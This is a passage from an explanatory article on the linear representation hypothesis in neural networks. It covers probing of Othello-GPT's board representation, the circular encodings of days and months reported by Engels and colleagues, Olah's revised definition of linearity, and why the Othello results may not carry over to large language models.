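The learned square vectors suggest that some of this structure comes from Othello-GPT itself. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. The figure was 3% for a probe trained on boards with random contents, and 24% for a probe trained on real boards encoded with random vectors. So a good part of the pattern arises because neighbouring squares tend to have related contents, but the network's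 activations add to it.

None of this shows that the network computes with separate square and content vectors. A stricter test would withhold all ownership labels for one square. The other squares would determine the shared parts of the probe, and labels for whether the held-out square is empty would determine that square's vector. If the probe could then identify who owns a disc there, the shared structure would have predicted a direction that the probe was not trained to find.

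### Circles of days and months

The days of the week are a clearer example of how a linear probe can succeed and still miss part of a representation. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange their representations of days and months in circles. They grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders, plotted the activations that each group reconstructed, and looked for shapes that can't be split into simpler parts. By their definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together.

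Suppose day j lies at the angle 2πj/7 on a circle. A linear probe can give each day the direction in which it lies. For an activation at day k, the score of day j is then

cos(2π(k − j)/7)

which is 1 for the correct day and at most 0.62 for any other. Seven directions therefore identify the day without error. But all seven lie in one plane, and moving forward by two days is the same rotation wherever it starts. A list of seven separate features would show neither fact. Engels and colleagues found by intervention that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles in tasks such as counting forward by a number of days.

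Engels and colleagues class features made of mutually exclusive options, such as breeds of dog, as reducible. The contents of a square on Othello-GPT's board take up two dimensions, but they are reducible by this definition because "mine", "theirs" and "empty" exclude one another.

Their work led Olah to revise his account of the hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he writes that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had mixed two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The second claim requires only that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to its scale. A feature that arranges days in a circle can meet both conditions. Olah considers the second claim much more important, because if it failed, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret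 a network's weights.

He also concludes that what he calls the "Li-Nanda exchange" still supports the hypothesis under the revised definition. Linear probes and added vectors test mathematical linearity, and a single property that a researcher picks in advance still corresponds to a direction even if it belongs to a larger shape. The same holds for the tensor product probe, which reads the board through a linear map. If its factors turned out to be real, they would change which parts of the encoding count as basic, but not the finding that the encoding is linear.

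The magnitude code of Csordás and colleagues is a more serious exception under this definition. The token vectors add together, but rescaling one changes the token's position in the sequence, not its intensity.

### From Othello-GPT to language models

For language models, evidence from the models themselves now matters more than Othello-GPT. Lee, Canby and colleagues list 11 papers with examples that support the hypothesis, including Nanda and colleagues' paper, and six with counterexamples. The supporting examples include sentiment, truthfulness and the location of places. The counterexamples include circles for days and months, and spirals for numbers in addition problems. Some of them count only against the version of the hypothesis in which features are one-dimensional. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version of the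 hypothesis is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but that directions approximate some features well.

These counts can't establish whether most features are linear, even with the Othello result added. Researchers choose which features to probe, they often use methods that can only find directions, and no one has a complete list of features to sample from.

Othello-GPT also differs from a language model in ways that probably favour a linear code. Nanda notes that Othello has far fewer states than the world that language describes, and that the network is probably larger than its task requires, while language models are always too small for theirs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) formalises the hypothesis for language models by describing a representation as a sum of features, with only a few of the many possible features active at once. In Othello-GPT,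 exactly 64 of the 192 combinations of square and content are true in any given position, and the network has room for all 192. Othello-GPT therefore doesn't test whether codes remain linear when features have to share dimensions.

Frequency in the training data may matter as well. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe work that found linear codes in the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose terms often appear together in the training data, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. Every square of the Othello board appears in almost every game, so Othello-GPT has no rare squares on which a linear code might fail.

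Even in Othello-GPT, some of what the network has learned isn't encoded as directions. Smith argues that a chess program with an internal board still has to work out which moves are legal, and may do so without any feature that represents the rules. Likewise, Othello-GPT encodes who owns each disc along directions in its activations, but the flanking rule is spread over the weights of many neurons.

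Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because of their labels, and the same could happen in any network whose features depend on a point of view that researchers haven't considered. Such mistakes are harder to correct in language models. Othello's rules determine the exact board for every position and provide a symmetry that singles out one set of labels. Researchers have neither when a linear probe fails to find honesty or intent in a language model, so they can't easily tell whether the model encodes the feature nonlinearly or they chose the wrong feature.
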